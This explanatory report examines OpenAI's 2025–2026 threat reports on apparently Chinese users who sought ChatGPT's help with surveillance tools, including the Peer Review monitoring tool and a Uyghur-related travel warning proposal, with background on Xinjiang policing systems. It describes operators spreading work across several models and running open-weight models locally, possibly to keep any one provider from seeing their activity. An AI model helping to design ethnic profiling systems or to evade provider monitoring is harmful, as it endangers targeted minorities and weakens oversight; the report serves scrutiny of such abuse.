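# OpenAI's findings on Chinese surveillance tools: the Peer Review case and the Uyghur-related requests

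## Who reported these cases, and what background do they need?

In 2025 OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, twice reported that it had banned users, probably in China, who wanted help with surveillance tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (21 February 2025) described a group of accounts that the company named Peer Review. Their operators used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a tool that monitors social media abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (7 October 2025) described several more users, including one who wanted a proposal for a system to give early warning of travel by "Uyghur-related" people. OpenAI saw no evidence that anyone ran either system on its models.

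The February date can be confusing because OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), a web version of the same case, is dated 1 February. The Star's news story *OpenAI bans accounts appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025), published on Monday 24 February, dates the release to the previous Friday, 21 February.

### The threat reports and their authors

Both findings come from OpenAI's public threat reports, which periodically describe users the company has banned for malicious use of its models and what those users did. The series began in February 2024, and OpenAI describes itself as the first AI lab to publish one. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the page announcing the October 2025 report, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) counted over 40 networks that OpenAI had disrupted and reported by then. The pace had picked up during the year. OpenAI disrupted ten operations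 in the three months before its June 2025 report, four of them probably Chinese, according to an NPR story published by GBH, a Boston public broadcaster.

Few of the cases in these reports involve surveillance. Peer Review was one of eight case studies in February, and the accounts linked to the Chinese government were one of seven in October. Most of the others deal with scams, hacking and covert influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who runs them.

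OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team reported these cases. OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025) records a company event on the day of the October release, where the host described the team as analysts, investigators and security engineers who combine OpenAI's own technology with traditional investigative methods. Ben Nimmo, the team's principal investigator, usually speaks for the reports. He studied medieval languages, worked as a journalist in Eastern Europe and came across Russian influence operations in the Baltic states in the early 2000s. He later co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, then led investigations at the research firm Graphika and threat intelligence at Meta.

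OpenAI chooses what goes into its reports, and the China section of the October report covers only a selection of the accounts it banned. OpenAI presents these cases as part of a wider argument for what it calls "democratic AI". It also paraphrased the users' prompts, quoting only the names of the tools and a few phrases, so outside readers cannot check the paraphrases against the originals.

### What OpenAI can see, and where its view ends

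An AI company such as OpenAI has the prompts its users type, the files and screenshots they upload, the text its models return and the times of these exchanges. OpenAI also has account data. Its report on government requests for user data mentions names, email addresses, payment information and transaction histories. Investigators can combine these records. In the Peer Review case, they noticed that the operators wrote in Chinese, kept mainland Chinese business hours and sent prompts in a volume and variety that suggested people were typing them by hand.

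OpenAI argues that this gives it a "unique vantage point". An email provider can see the accounts an operation registers, and a social network can see the posts it publishes. An AI company sees some of the work in between, often of several kinds, because the same people use its model for code, translations and paperwork. One Chinese influence operation in the June 2025 report used ChatGPT to write a performance review that described in detail how the staff had set up and run the operation. OpenAI compared the review with the network's activity on social media, and the two matched closely.

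That kind of check is much harder with surveillance, because a monitoring tool can read other people's posts without publishing anything, while an influence operation has to produce material that outsiders can find. When a user tells ChatGPT that a tool exists and that the security services receive its reports, OpenAI may have no other evidence for either claim.

OpenAI cannot see what users do with an answer after they copy it and leave. It wrote in February that it could not see whether, how or where anyone had deployed the code it saw. In October, Nimmo said that OpenAI also had no evidence on whether anyone had built or used the tool in the Uyghur-related proposal. He compared such cases to briefly shining a flashlight on a set of activity.

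Users can also move to another company. Nimmo told the October audience about an influence operation that OpenAI banned in 2024. Its social media accounts went silent for about ten weeks, then resumed posting with text that OpenAI's models had not written. OpenAI could say little more until Anthropic, a rival AI company, caught and banned the same operation and published a report on it.

Abuse is also hard to detect because most of the requests look harmless one at a time. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of prompts, such as requests to translate a text or modify code, that could come from an abuser or from anybody else. Its investigators therefore look for patterns in behaviour over many conversations. A user who asked for one translation and one bug fix, without stating a purpose, would probably escape them.

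#### Access from China

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. People there reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), a service that passes their traffic through a server in another country to disguise their location. In October OpenAI wrote that one of the users it had banned was "possibly" doing this. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a later group, also probably from China, that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and asked for help designing social media monitoring systems, among other things.

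VPNs make a user's apparent location unreliable, so investigators have to rely on language, working hours and the content of the requests. VPNs also affect which users appear in the evidence, because a Chinese official or contractor on ChatGPT is using a foreign service that is not supposed to be available in China. OpenAI judged that the activity in its October report was consistent with individuals using ChatGPT, not with large-scale adoption by institutions. Its logs contain almost no information about how Chinese agencies use Chinese models.

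#### Open-weight models

ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so the company can read the logs and close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model, by contrast, lets anyone download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model turns a prompt into an answer. Anyone with these files can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see how they use it and nobody can ban them from it. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families of open-weight models, and most of the references in the Peer Review code were to a Llama model.

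OpenAI wrote in February that assessing the operation's impact would require help from others, including "operators of any open-source models". But the operator of a downloaded model may well be the person under investigation, and if the model came from Meta, Meta would have no record of the prompts.

### The rules that the users broke

OpenAI gave different grounds in its two reports. In February it cited its ban on using AI for "communications surveillance, or unauthorized monitoring of individuals", including by or on behalf of a government or authoritarian regime that wants to curb people's freedoms. In October it wrote that accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities had violated its "policies on national security uses".

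Unlike the February rule, which concerns what a user does to other people, the national security rule concerns the purpose of the work and requires users to get permission. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* that took effect on 29 October 2025 prohibited "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". An approved government customer could therefore do work for which OpenAI would ban another user.

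OpenAI has since rewritten the rules again. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, extend the approval requirement to law enforcement. They also forbid users to aggregate, monitor or profile people's private or sensitive information without authorisation, to classify individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits, and to predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from their traits or from profiling. A system that checks travellers against police records because someone has classed them as Uyghur-related would probably break several of these rules.

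For governments that get approval, the policies refer to a separate set of principles, in which OpenAI promises not to support "mass domestic surveillance". This includes unauthorised or unconstrained monitoring, the use of inferred sensitive traits to disadvantage people, and retaliation against people who lawfully exercise their rights. "Domestic" means a government's surveillance of its own population or of others within its jurisdiction. That would cover warnings about Uyghurs travelling inside China, but OpenAI would have to rely on its other rules to forbid Chinese monitoring of a protest in Berlin.

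### Public opinion monitoring

The Chinese name of the tool in the Peer Review case contained the word 舆情 (*yuqing*), usually translated as "public opinion". In China the word also refers to public opinion monitoring, the practice of tracking online discussion and reporting on it to officials or companies, and to the industry that serves this practice. Officials want to hear early about complaints and scandals, and businesses want to know what people think of their brands.

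OpenAI calls the software a "social media listening tool", a term from marketing. Such a tool collects posts on chosen subjects and analyses them. A shoe company can use one to find out why customers dislike a new model, and a police force can use much the same functions to find out who is calling for a demonstration. Whether a tool is being used for market research or surveillance depends more on the client and the search terms than on the software.

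This also helps explain why the users OpenAI banned were mostly asking for help with paperwork. An industry that sells to government departments needs proposals, project plans and promotional material, and office workers everywhere now ask chatbots to draft them.

### Xinjiang and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform

The Uyghurs are a Turkic, mostly Muslim people of nearly 12 million from Xinjiang, a region in China's far west that many of them call East Turkestan. In 2014 the Chinese government began a "Strike Hard" campaign there, which it said targeted violent terrorism. Cameras, police checkpoints and data centres spread across the region over the following years, and by 2017 the authorities had put more than a million Uyghurs in camps, according to *China's Technogenocide*, a 2026 report by Cota, Elkins and other Yale students. The advocacy group Campaign for Uyghurs published the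 report, which has the tone of a campaign but brings together a good deal of earlier research.

The best-documented part of the surveillance is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a policing system that has operated since at least August 2016. Human Rights Watch first wrote about it in February 2018. Between January 2018 and February 2019, the organisation also reverse engineered the mobile app that police and other officials use to connect to the system (Human Rights Watch, 2019). It worked with Cure53, a German security firm, according to Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group Details How China Uses a Mobile App*. Reverse engineering shows what information an app collects from officials and what tasks it assigns them, and so which people and behaviour the system targets. This is stronger evidence than a brochure or a sales pitch because the researchers examined the working software.

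IJOP combines data that would normally be kept separately. The sources Cota and colleagues list include cameras, some with facial recognition or night vision, and "wifi sniffers", which pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Checkpoints supply number plates and identity card numbers. The system also draws on records of vehicle ownership, health, family planning, banking and legal matters, and on officials' notes from home visits, where they ask people about their families, neighbours and religious practice. It tracks people's movements through their phones, identity cards and vehicles.

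The system uses all this to flag people whose behaviour it classes as suspicious, sometimes on very slight grounds. Cota and colleagues give examples such as using more electricity than normal, not using the front door, storing a lot of food at home, giving money to a mosque and being related to someone with foreign links. It then alerts officials, who can open an investigation through the app, or police at a checkpoint, who receive the warning in real time and stop the person. Human Rights Watch found that the authorities detained some of the people the system flagged and sent them to political education camps and other facilities. The proposal that a user brought to ChatGPT in 2025 had a similar basic design, comparing travel bookings with police records.

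The information about the app is several years old, because the researchers finished their work on it in February 2019. Cota and colleagues report that, as of 2023, nearly three million Uyghurs were subject to forced labour, and that over half a million of the detainees are now in formal prisons. These figures are estimates, since independent researchers cannot work freely in Xinjiang. The United States government determined in 2021 that China was committing genocide there.

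The Chinese government has repeatedly denied abusing the human rights of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, as the website Breezy Scroll noted in its coverage of OpenAI's October report. Beijing has called the camps there re-education centres and says it ended them in 2019.

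## What did OpenAI find in the Peer Review case?

OpenAI's researchers found the campaign because someone working on a monitoring tool used the company's technology to debug some of the tool's code, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (2025). OpenAI banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, which it named Peer Review because the operators were promoting and reviewing surveillance software. The company did not publish how many accounts there were or when they were active, but it suspected that several people had shared one of them.

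Ben Nimmo said this was the first AI-powered surveillance tool of its kind that OpenAI had uncovered. Software for monitoring public opinion is much older in China. The Beijing company GoLaxy was marketing such a system to officials and businesses by 2009, according to Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026), a study of the Chinese industry.

### Research, screenshots and comments

The operators used ChatGPT for four kinds of work, only one of which directly involved the surveillance tool. For basic research, they used it like a search engine to look up public information about American think tanks and about politicians and officials in Australia, Cambodia and the United States. They could have found the same facts elsewhere, so these queries mostly show what the operators were interested in.

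The operators also gave ChatGPT screenshots of English-language documents to read, translate and analyse. Some were announcements of Uyghur rights protests in Western cities, which the operators may have copied from social media. Others appeared to concern diplomacy and government in the Indo-Pacific region. OpenAI did not have enough evidence to determine whether the documents were authentic or how the operators had obtained them.

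The operators also had the model write short and medium-length comments about American politics and Chinese dissident organisations, notably Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing banned in 1999. They occasionally asked it to write as an English speaker called "Thompson". OpenAI could not find any of these comments online. In Sponsored Discontent, another case in the same report, it did find ChatGPT's comments about the Chinese dissident Cai Xia on X, posted by accounts that posed as Indians and Americans. The "Thompson" comments may therefore have been drafts or tests, although OpenAI could also have missed them.

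The remaining work was on the monitoring tool, for which the operators wanted promotional material and working code. OpenAI judged that very little of the cluster's output was for publication, and that much more went into internal material or developing the operators' capabilities. For this reason, OpenAI listed Peer Review as a surveillance case, separately from the influence operations in its report.

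### The pitches for Qianyue

The operators called their product the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant" (千阅境外舆情AI助手; *Qianyue* means roughly "a thousand readings"). They had ChatGPT write detailed descriptions of it in the style of sales pitches. According to these descriptions, the tool collected and analysed posts and comments from platforms such as X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit. One of its purposes was to find conversations about Chinese political and social topics, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and pass the results to the Chinese authorities.

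A Uyghur group in Berlin might use Facebook to announce a march. If the tool worked as described, it would pick up the post, and Chinese officials could learn the time and place beforehand. Organisers make such posts public so that people will come, so the tool would not have to break into a private account.

The operators also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had already been sent to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents who were watching protests in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and elsewhere. Since this was proofreading, the claims probably came from the operators. It is harder to tell whether the operators or ChatGPT came up with the features in the longer descriptions, because a chatbot asked for a sales pitch will often add its own selling points, and OpenAI has not published the prompts.

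OpenAI could not independently verify any of the descriptions, and anyone writing a sales pitch has a reason to exaggerate. That reason is fairly strong in China's public opinion industry, which Ohlberg describes as a fragmented and competitive market. Many vendors offer overlapping products, and government agencies buy from many firms, often local ones. A small vendor that could point to embassies and intelligence agents among its readers would stand out.

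The claim is still plausible because a product like Qianyue would have had potential buyers, whether or not anyone bought it. Ohlberg found that many companies in the industry publicly list security and military bodies among their clients, and one of them, Beijing TRS Information Technology, names the Ministry of State Security. Chinese departments also worry that a scandal can start abroad, so a growing number of authorities, even in small cities with few international connections, want their providers to cover Western platforms as well as domestic ones.

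OpenAI's description of the tool has changed slightly. In February 2025 it wrote that the operators "claimed to have used" the tool to send real-time reports to the Chinese security services. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025), published that October, described the case as "aimed at designing" a tool that the operators claimed was for the security forces. Unlike the February wording, this could describe an unfinished tool. OpenAI did not explain the change, but the October wording is easier to defend, because the company saw people working on the code and never saw a report reach an official. Nimmo made a similar reservation on a press call before the February release. The Star reported that he called the case a "pretty troubling glimpse" of a non-democratic actor using American AI, "according to the materials they were generating themselves".

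### The code and the models behind it

The technical evidence came from a separate account in the cluster, whose user asked ChatGPT to debug and modify code that appeared to be for running the monitoring tool. This is better evidence than the pitches because someone who asks for debugging help has some code, while a pitch can advertise software that doesn't exist. It doesn't show that the tool worked, since programmers also debug early prototypes. OpenAI has not published the code or explained how the tool was supposed to collect posts from Facebook or X before analysing them.

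Most of the code's references to a model for analysis and text generation were to "llama3.1:8b", deployed through Ollama. Llama 3.1 is a family of open-weight models that Meta released in July 2024. The "8b" version has 8 billion parameters and is the smallest of three sizes; the largest has 405 billion. Ollama is a program that downloads models and runs them on the user's own computer. One version of the model, Ollama's *llama3.1:8b-text-q6_K*, is a 6.6-gigabyte file, small enough to store on an ordinary laptop. A model of this size is much weaker than the ones behind ChatGPT, but it handles several languages and can summarise long texts. A tool for sorting social media posts may not need much more than that.

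The choice of model limited what OpenAI could do about the tool. Ollama says it does not see users' prompts or data when they run models locally. If the code worked, the tool could have kept running without OpenAI's models after OpenAI closed the accounts.

The ban deprived the operators of a tool that wrote their advertising, translated their screenshots and fixed their code. OpenAI did not report that ChatGPT had refused any of these requests. But other chatbots could do the same jobs, and the operators already knew about some of them. The account used to debug the code also referred to Alibaba's Qwen and to an unspecified model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer.

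Nimmo said that the actor "at least mentions" using several models, but that the reason was unclear, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). He suggested that the operators might have wanted to "break up their signal", which would mean dividing the work so that no single AI company could see all of it. They may also have been testing which model was cheapest or worked best, as developers often do. Ohlberg reports that firms in China's public opinion industry have been building DeepSeek's models into their products.

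#### Malware and phishing

The same account debugged code apparently meant to analyse malware. Security companies analyse malware to defend their customers, and attackers do it to improve their own, so this activity alone is weak evidence of the user's intentions.

The user also had ChatGPT write what looked like an end-of-year performance review. In it, the user claimed to have generated phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, for unspecified clients in China. OpenAI saw no evidence that the user had written these emails with AI, and the user did not claim to have done so. OpenAI also did not report finding any of the emails or their targets. Staff may exaggerate in performance reviews, but claiming to have done phishing would be unlikely to impress a manager who had not asked for it. If the claim is true, at least one person in the cluster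 had experience with hacking as well as with monitoring public posts.

### Meta's reply

OpenAI's findings were awkward for Meta, because people in Washington who favoured a harder line on China were already criticising it for releasing its models openly. In a statement published by The Star, Meta said that if its model was involved, it was probably one of many available to the users, including models made in China. Meta added that restricting Western technology might make little difference to bad actors. Its representative said China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in technology, and Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American companies were.

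The references to Qwen and DeepSeek support Meta's argument, since the operators could probably have built the tool around a Chinese model if Llama had not existed. But most of the references in the code were to Llama, so the operators seem to have had some reason to prefer it, at least for a while. Meta did not say that it could have detected or stopped them. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, the version before this one, prohibits espionage and asks the public to report violations by email, which is little help against people who run the model in private.

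OpenAI also had an interest in how people understood the case. It kept its own leading models closed and competed with Meta, and in the preceding months it had been warning American politicians about the threat from Chinese AI. Only OpenAI has seen its evidence about Llama, though its interest in the case does not make that evidence wrong.

### Who ran the accounts?

OpenAI concluded that the operators "likely originated in China", based on "behavioral patterns and other findings". It published only the behavioral patterns, which were prompts in Chinese, activity during mainland business hours and signs of manual typing.

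None of these would prove much alone. People write Chinese in many countries, and Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Western Australia are all in the same time zone as Beijing. OpenAI did not specify whether the operators used Simplified characters, which would have pointed more strongly to the mainland, or Traditional ones, which are standard in Taiwan. Manual typing suggests that people rather than software sent the prompts, but those people could have been anywhere.

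The evidence is stronger when taken together, and the content of the work strengthens it further. The operators were preparing a product for the Chinese authorities, writing comments about groups that Beijing opposes, and describing clients in China. A Chinese origin is by far the simplest explanation. Someone who wanted to frame China could have faked all this, but only by doing a lot of routine office work in private conversations that OpenAI staff might never read.

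It is much harder to say who employed them. The regular hours and performance review suggest that this was a job, and the sales pitches and mention of "clients" suggest a private contractor more than a police department. But many companies in the industry that Ohlberg describes are offshoots of official media or have other ties to them, and others grew out of state research institutes, so an employee could be selling to the state and working for part of it at the same time. The operators could also have been freelancers, or employees of more than one organisation. OpenAI did not name an employer, so The New York Times went further than the published evidence when it wrote that a "Chinese security operation" had built the tool.

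OpenAI had better clues in a later case but still could not establish which institution the users belonged to. In June 2026 it described the users behind the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign, who wrote in Simplified Chinese and repeatedly used terms typical of people associated with China's public security system. They asked for risk assessments about protests, petitioners and incidents involving the police. OpenAI reported no comparable vocabulary from the Peer Review accounts.

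### No trace of Qianyue elsewhere

Searches in Chinese and English found no source that independently identifies Qianyue or the company that made it. Ohlberg's study names a number of firms and products in the industry but doesn't mention Qianyue.

The product may never have reached the market, or its makers may have sold it under another name. If the customers really were intelligence agencies, there might be no public record of a sale, because such agencies typically do not disclose details of what they buy. Local governments publish many of their contracts, so a tool that sold widely to them would probably have left some trace. The lack of any public trace therefore makes it somewhat less likely that Qianyue was a commercial success, but hardly changes the likelihood that it was a small project for a secretive client.

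For Peer Review, OpenAI published the product's name but no code, web addresses or company names, which left outside researchers little to work with. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone had deployed the tool, and no outside researcher appears to have found out since. It shared more in a North Korea-related case in the same report, where it passed web addresses from the suspects' code to an online scanning service, and security companies can now detect the harmful files.

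## What did the accounts reported in October 2025 ask for?

OpenAI described five requests from the users it reported in October 2025. Two were for help planning systems that would monitor large numbers of people, and three were for research on critics, activists and the news. OpenAI published less about these users than about Peer Review. Its account of them is about three pages long and includes no code, list of other AI models or evidence about working hours.

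### The social media "probe"

One user asked ChatGPT to help design promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe" (探针). The user said the probe could scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The work was purportedly for a government client, whom OpenAI did not identify.

The request resembles the Qianyue pitches in the Peer Review case and lists nearly the same platforms, with TikTok in place of Telegram. OpenAI mentioned the two cases together but did not connect the users. Two unrelated sellers could easily have come up with such similar lists, since these are some of the largest sites where people discuss China beyond the direct reach of its censors. China blocks most of them, and TikTok's owner offers a different app there, so the probe would have picked up mainly people abroad, plus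 people in China who use VPNs.

"Ethnic, religious and political content" is a category so broad that it could include a video of a Uyghur wedding, a post about Ramadan or a complaint about a tax. "Extremist speech" might be fairly narrow, depending on who defines it. A working product would need a more specific list of search terms, and OpenAI did not report whether the user had one.

The user did not use ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and OpenAI could not verify that a Chinese government entity had used the monitoring tool. The project plans suggest that the user had moved beyond an advertising idea, but vendors also write such plans for bids they lose.

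### The Uyghur-related proposal

A second user, "likely connected to a government entity", asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model. The system would analyse transport bookings, compare them with police records and give early warning of travel by people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk.

OpenAI also published the Chinese name, 高危涉维吾尔关注人员流入预警模型, which includes a phrase missing from the English version, 关注人员 ("people of concern"), so the user may have meant people the police were already watching. Chinese police use 涉, the character translated as "related", in labels for people involved in drugs (涉毒) or terrorism (涉恐). "Inflow" implies that people are travelling to a particular place, but OpenAI did not report which one. "Model" (模型) can refer to any set of rules for analysing data, not just an AI model. OpenAI could not confirm what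 technology the user intended or whether a Chinese government entity had used such a tool.

#### How the system would treat one traveller

Suppose a Uyghur teacher in Kashgar, in southern Xinjiang, books a train to a city in eastern China to visit her brother. She has to give her identity card number to buy the ticket. The booking then contains her name, destination and arrival time.

The system would then look for her in police records. OpenAI did not report which records the user wanted to include, but the police hold many. According to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017), a study of police documents, officers routinely collected people's addresses, family relations and religious affiliations. Mozur and Krolik reported in *A Surveillance Net Blankets China's Cities, Giving Police Vast Powers* (2019) that the identity card system also records ethnicity.

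If the teacher's record matched the category, the system would send a warning, perhaps days before she boarded the train. OpenAI doesn't describe what the police would do next. They might ignore the warning, call her brother, question her at the station or stop her from leaving Kashgar.

None of this requires advanced AI, because matching two lists by identity number is ordinary database work. The harder parts are getting access to the bookings and police files and deciding whom the system should look for.

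#### Who counts as "Uyghur-related" and "high-risk"?

OpenAI called this "an otherwise undefined category", and its definition would determine whom the system flagged. If "high-risk" meant a conviction for a violent crime, the teacher, who we can suppose has never been in trouble with the police, would not trigger a warning. If the police treated every Uyghur from southern Xinjiang as high-risk, she would trigger one every time she bought a ticket. The broadest definition would cover nearly 12 million Uyghurs.

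"Uyghur-related" could also include people who are not Uyghurs, such as the teacher's Han Chinese husband or a Kazakh colleague on the same booking. Police in Xinjiang have drawn connections at least as loose. The Intercept (2021) described a police intelligence report in Ürümqi, the regional capital, about a relative of a purported extremist. She had seen an offer of free travel to Yunnan province in a chat group called "Travelers". The authorities took an interest in the group, which included Kazakhs and Kyrgyz as well as Uyghurs, because of its members' ethnic and family ties.

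The police records could also cause errors. If the proposed system treated a flag from Xinjiang's IJOP system as evidence of risk, officers at the teacher's destination could be warned about her because of a weak suspicion in Kashgar, and they might know nothing else about her. She would also have little chance of correcting the mistake. As of 2017, Human Rights Watch found no legal way for people to learn that the police had put them in a watched category, or to contest it.

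An officer warned about every Uyghur passenger would soon stop reading the warnings, so the police would have a practical reason to narrow the category, though the shorter list could still be arbitrary.

#### What ChatGPT supplied

OpenAI reported that the user asked only for a general proposal, not for help building the system. It did not report whether ChatGPT wrote the proposal. OpenAI knew what the proposal contained, so at least an outline must have appeared in the conversation, but the published account doesn't make clear whether the user or ChatGPT supplied it.

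There is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped with the Uyghur-related proposal and the probe. OpenAI recorded no refusal of either, although it recorded refusals elsewhere in the October report, for instance when Russian-speaking malware developers asked directly for malicious code. The evidence is weak because the section on China is short and includes little about ChatGPT's answers. A well-written proposal could have helped the user win approval or money for the project, but it would not have given the user access to bookings or police files.

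### The profiling requests

Other users, who also appeared to have links to Chinese government entities, asked about specific targets. One asked ChatGPT to identify the funding sources of an X account that criticised the Chinese government. Another asked who had organised a petition in the country of Mongolia. OpenAI did not say what the petition was about.

ChatGPT gave both users only publicly available information, which did not include the funding sources or the organisers' identities. OpenAI did not say whether ChatGPT had declined to look for these details or had looked and found nothing. If it had found nothing, the result depended on how well the donors and organisers had hidden themselves, and a better search tool might have exposed them.

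A third user asked ChatGPT to identify and summarise each day's breaking news relevant to China, including sensitive subjects such as the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre and the birthday of the Dalai Lama, the exiled Tibetan Buddhist leader. OpenAI compared this kind of request to an internet or social media search, and did not report what ChatGPT returned. An editor at a foreign newspaper might want the same summary, but this request was suspicious because of the user's apparent employer.

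#### The limits of the October evidence

OpenAI selected these cases and did not publish a total, so readers can't use them to estimate how common such requests are. OpenAI judged that individuals rather than institutions were using ChatGPT, but that does not establish whether an official was following a manager's orders or privately using a chatbot to finish a document faster.

The users' links to the government are also hard to assess, because OpenAI published its conclusions, qualified with words such as "likely" and "apparently", but none of the evidence behind them. For Peer Review, it had at least mentioned the language of the prompts and the operators' working hours. When OpenAI mentioned the Uyghur-related proposal again in June 2026, it dropped the "likely".

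### Earlier police systems for warning of Uyghur arrivals

Chinese police were trying to buy systems much like the one in the proposal years before ChatGPT existed. The closest match is the "Police Cloud", which Human Rights Watch studied through tenders, in which police bureaus invite companies to bid for a contract. Police in Shandong and Jiangsu provinces and the city of Tianjin published these tenders between 2015 and September 2017.

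Police Clouds combine police files with hotel, flight and train records, and with data from other departments and private companies. The city of Weihai in Shandong wanted to integrate 63 types of police data with 115 types from 43 other government departments and industries.

Police in Jinan, the capital of Shandong, wanted a system that would "analyze the focus personnel who have come to Jinan" and warn officers about them based on combinations of characteristics, including ethnicity and criminal record. "Focus personnel" is a police term for people under special watch. The Ministry of Public Security's seven categories include drug users and wanted persons, but also people who "undermine stability" and petitioners, who complain to the government about official abuses. Like the 2025 proposal, the Jinan plan would have used travel records and police files to alert officers to certain arrivals.

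Tianjin's Police Cloud, which cost around 4 million US dollars, was supposed to monitor "Uyghurs from South Xinjiang", find out where they lived and track their movements on a map. Police in Yancheng, Jiangsu, wanted to follow vehicles registered in Xinjiang.

A tender shows what the police wanted to buy, but they may have received less. The newspaper Shandong Legal Daily, however, described a system in use in Shandong called "Morning at 8", which analysed the previous day's data from hotels, internet cafés, civil aviation and other sources and sent alerts to officers' phones every morning. An officer told the paper that it alerted them to people involved in terrorism or in undermining stability who had entered their area.

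The newspaper gave an example from September 2015. A drug user named Mai checked into a hotel in Dongying District, and officers went to see him after receiving an alert. They learned that his sister had been in trouble for "endangering state security" and placed him under closer monitoring because of this.

This account came from a Chinese legal newspaper describing the police's success, so it probably shows the system at its best. Human Rights Watch also found reports that data was incompatible, that other agencies resisted sharing their records, and that too few officers could analyse the data. Two experts it consulted doubted that the police had enough data to track large numbers of people in real time.

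The 2025 proposal may have offered earlier warnings than "Morning at 8", which reported on the previous day, because a system that reads bookings could alert the police before a traveller sets out.

#### Cameras that look for Uyghur faces

Other systems use facial recognition. In April 2019 Paul Mozur of The New York Times reported that Chinese police were using cameras with software that classified people by whether they looked Uyghur and made the results searchable. According to a summary of the story by Hong Kong Free Press (2019), one city in central China had run such checks 500,000 times in a single month. Police in the eastern cities of Hangzhou and Wenzhou, outside Xinjiang, also used the technology.

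The Times found that almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought such technology, as quoted in The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019). IPVM, an American research group that covers the video surveillance industry, later identified a dozen departments that were deploying it, according to its *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms*.

Some vendors promised to detect new arrivals. On its website, the Chinese company CloudWalk said that if one Uyghur lived in a neighbourhood and six appeared within 20 days, its system would immediately send an alarm. Mozur found this in the company's marketing material, so it is evidence of what CloudWalk thought the police would buy, but it doesn't show that anyone received such an alarm.

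IPVM gave the Los Angeles Times (2021) screenshots of support documents for a police surveillance platform made by Dahua, one of China's largest camera makers. The documents listed a "real-time warning for Uighurs" and another for "non-local Uighurs". The second warning is close in purpose to the 2025 proposal because it singles out Uyghurs from elsewhere. A guide to another Dahua policing tool included a category for "Uighurs with hidden terrorist inclinations", though there is no obvious way for a camera to detect such inclinations.

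In evidence to the Uyghur Tribunal, an unofficial inquiry in London, Healy (2021) described the same function in Heart of City, Dahua's city-management software. Conor Healy worked for IPVM, so his evidence doesn't independently confirm the screenshots. But he pointed out that facial recognition software doesn't automatically classify faces by ethnicity. Developers have to build that function separately, with thousands of labelled Uyghur faces and probably thousands of hours of work, which makes it hard to explain as an accident.

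Dahua denies all this. On its question-and-answer page, *Facial Recognition Technology*, the company says it "has not and never will provide solutions targeting any specific ethnic group". That is hard to reconcile with the support documents, although they alone don't prove that a particular police force turned the warnings on.

A camera can only detect people once they have arrived, and it may misidentify a Kazakh as a Uyghur or miss a Uyghur altogether. A system based on bookings would use the ethnicity in a person's official records and wouldn't need facial recognition.

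#### Access to the data

By 2019 the police and some private companies already had much of what the proposed system would need. Mozur and Krolik found that police in Zhengzhou, a large city in central China, could make lists of people and set virtual alarms that went off when someone on a list approached a particular location. A contractor called Shenfenbao had real-time records of the guests at some 1,200 hotels in the southern city of Xiamen. When a salesman demonstrated the system by searching for a common name, it returned three guests, with their room numbers, check-in times, ages and ethnicity. Mozur and Krolik wrote that it was unclear how well the police were using their new tools.

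More recent reporting suggests that police interest in prediction continued. *'An Invisible Cage'* (Mozur, Xiao and Liu, 2022) described Chinese systems that search people's data for patterns and are supposed to predict crimes or protests.

This makes the 2025 proposal more believable, because the user was asking for something that Chinese police had wanted for a decade and had partly obtained. It also makes the proposal less novel, because a police force with a working Police Cloud might have been able to produce similar warnings by changing its search criteria, without ChatGPT or new software.

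### Monitoring in OpenAI's 2026 reports

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese government. These reports also mentioned the systematic use of AI for monitoring and profiling, mostly with open-weight models that the police ran on their own machines.

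According to one of the user's monthly reports, provincial teams had "experimented" with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8. The first two are language models, which could sort and summarise posts. YOLOv8, from the Western company Ultralytics, detects objects such as people and vehicles in images and video. It could help a monitoring team search footage, though it doesn't identify individuals by itself.

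OpenAI could not confirm the claim, and "experimented" might mean anything from a week of tests to a system in daily use. But the user was a better source than most, because OpenAI matched several of their other claims to activity it found online, including a rare hashtag from a campaign against a Japanese politician. If the claim about the models is also true, the police were using ChatGPT to edit paperwork while doing some of their most important AI work where OpenAI could not see it.

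OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, released in June 2026, gives the most detailed account of an answer from ChatGPT. Users in the "Tech and Tariffs" group asked for a concept for an AI system to monitor public opinion online. They wanted it to scrape information they defined as "harmful" from "key persons" on social media, store logs, download videos for large-scale analysis and send risk notifications. "Key persons" sounds much like the "focus personnel" in the Police Cloud tenders, but OpenAI did not publish the Chinese term.

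ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, which any company with a large video archive has to do. It gave no ideas for collecting the data for surveillance, so the users would have had to find scraping methods elsewhere. OpenAI did not say whether the model had left these out deliberately.

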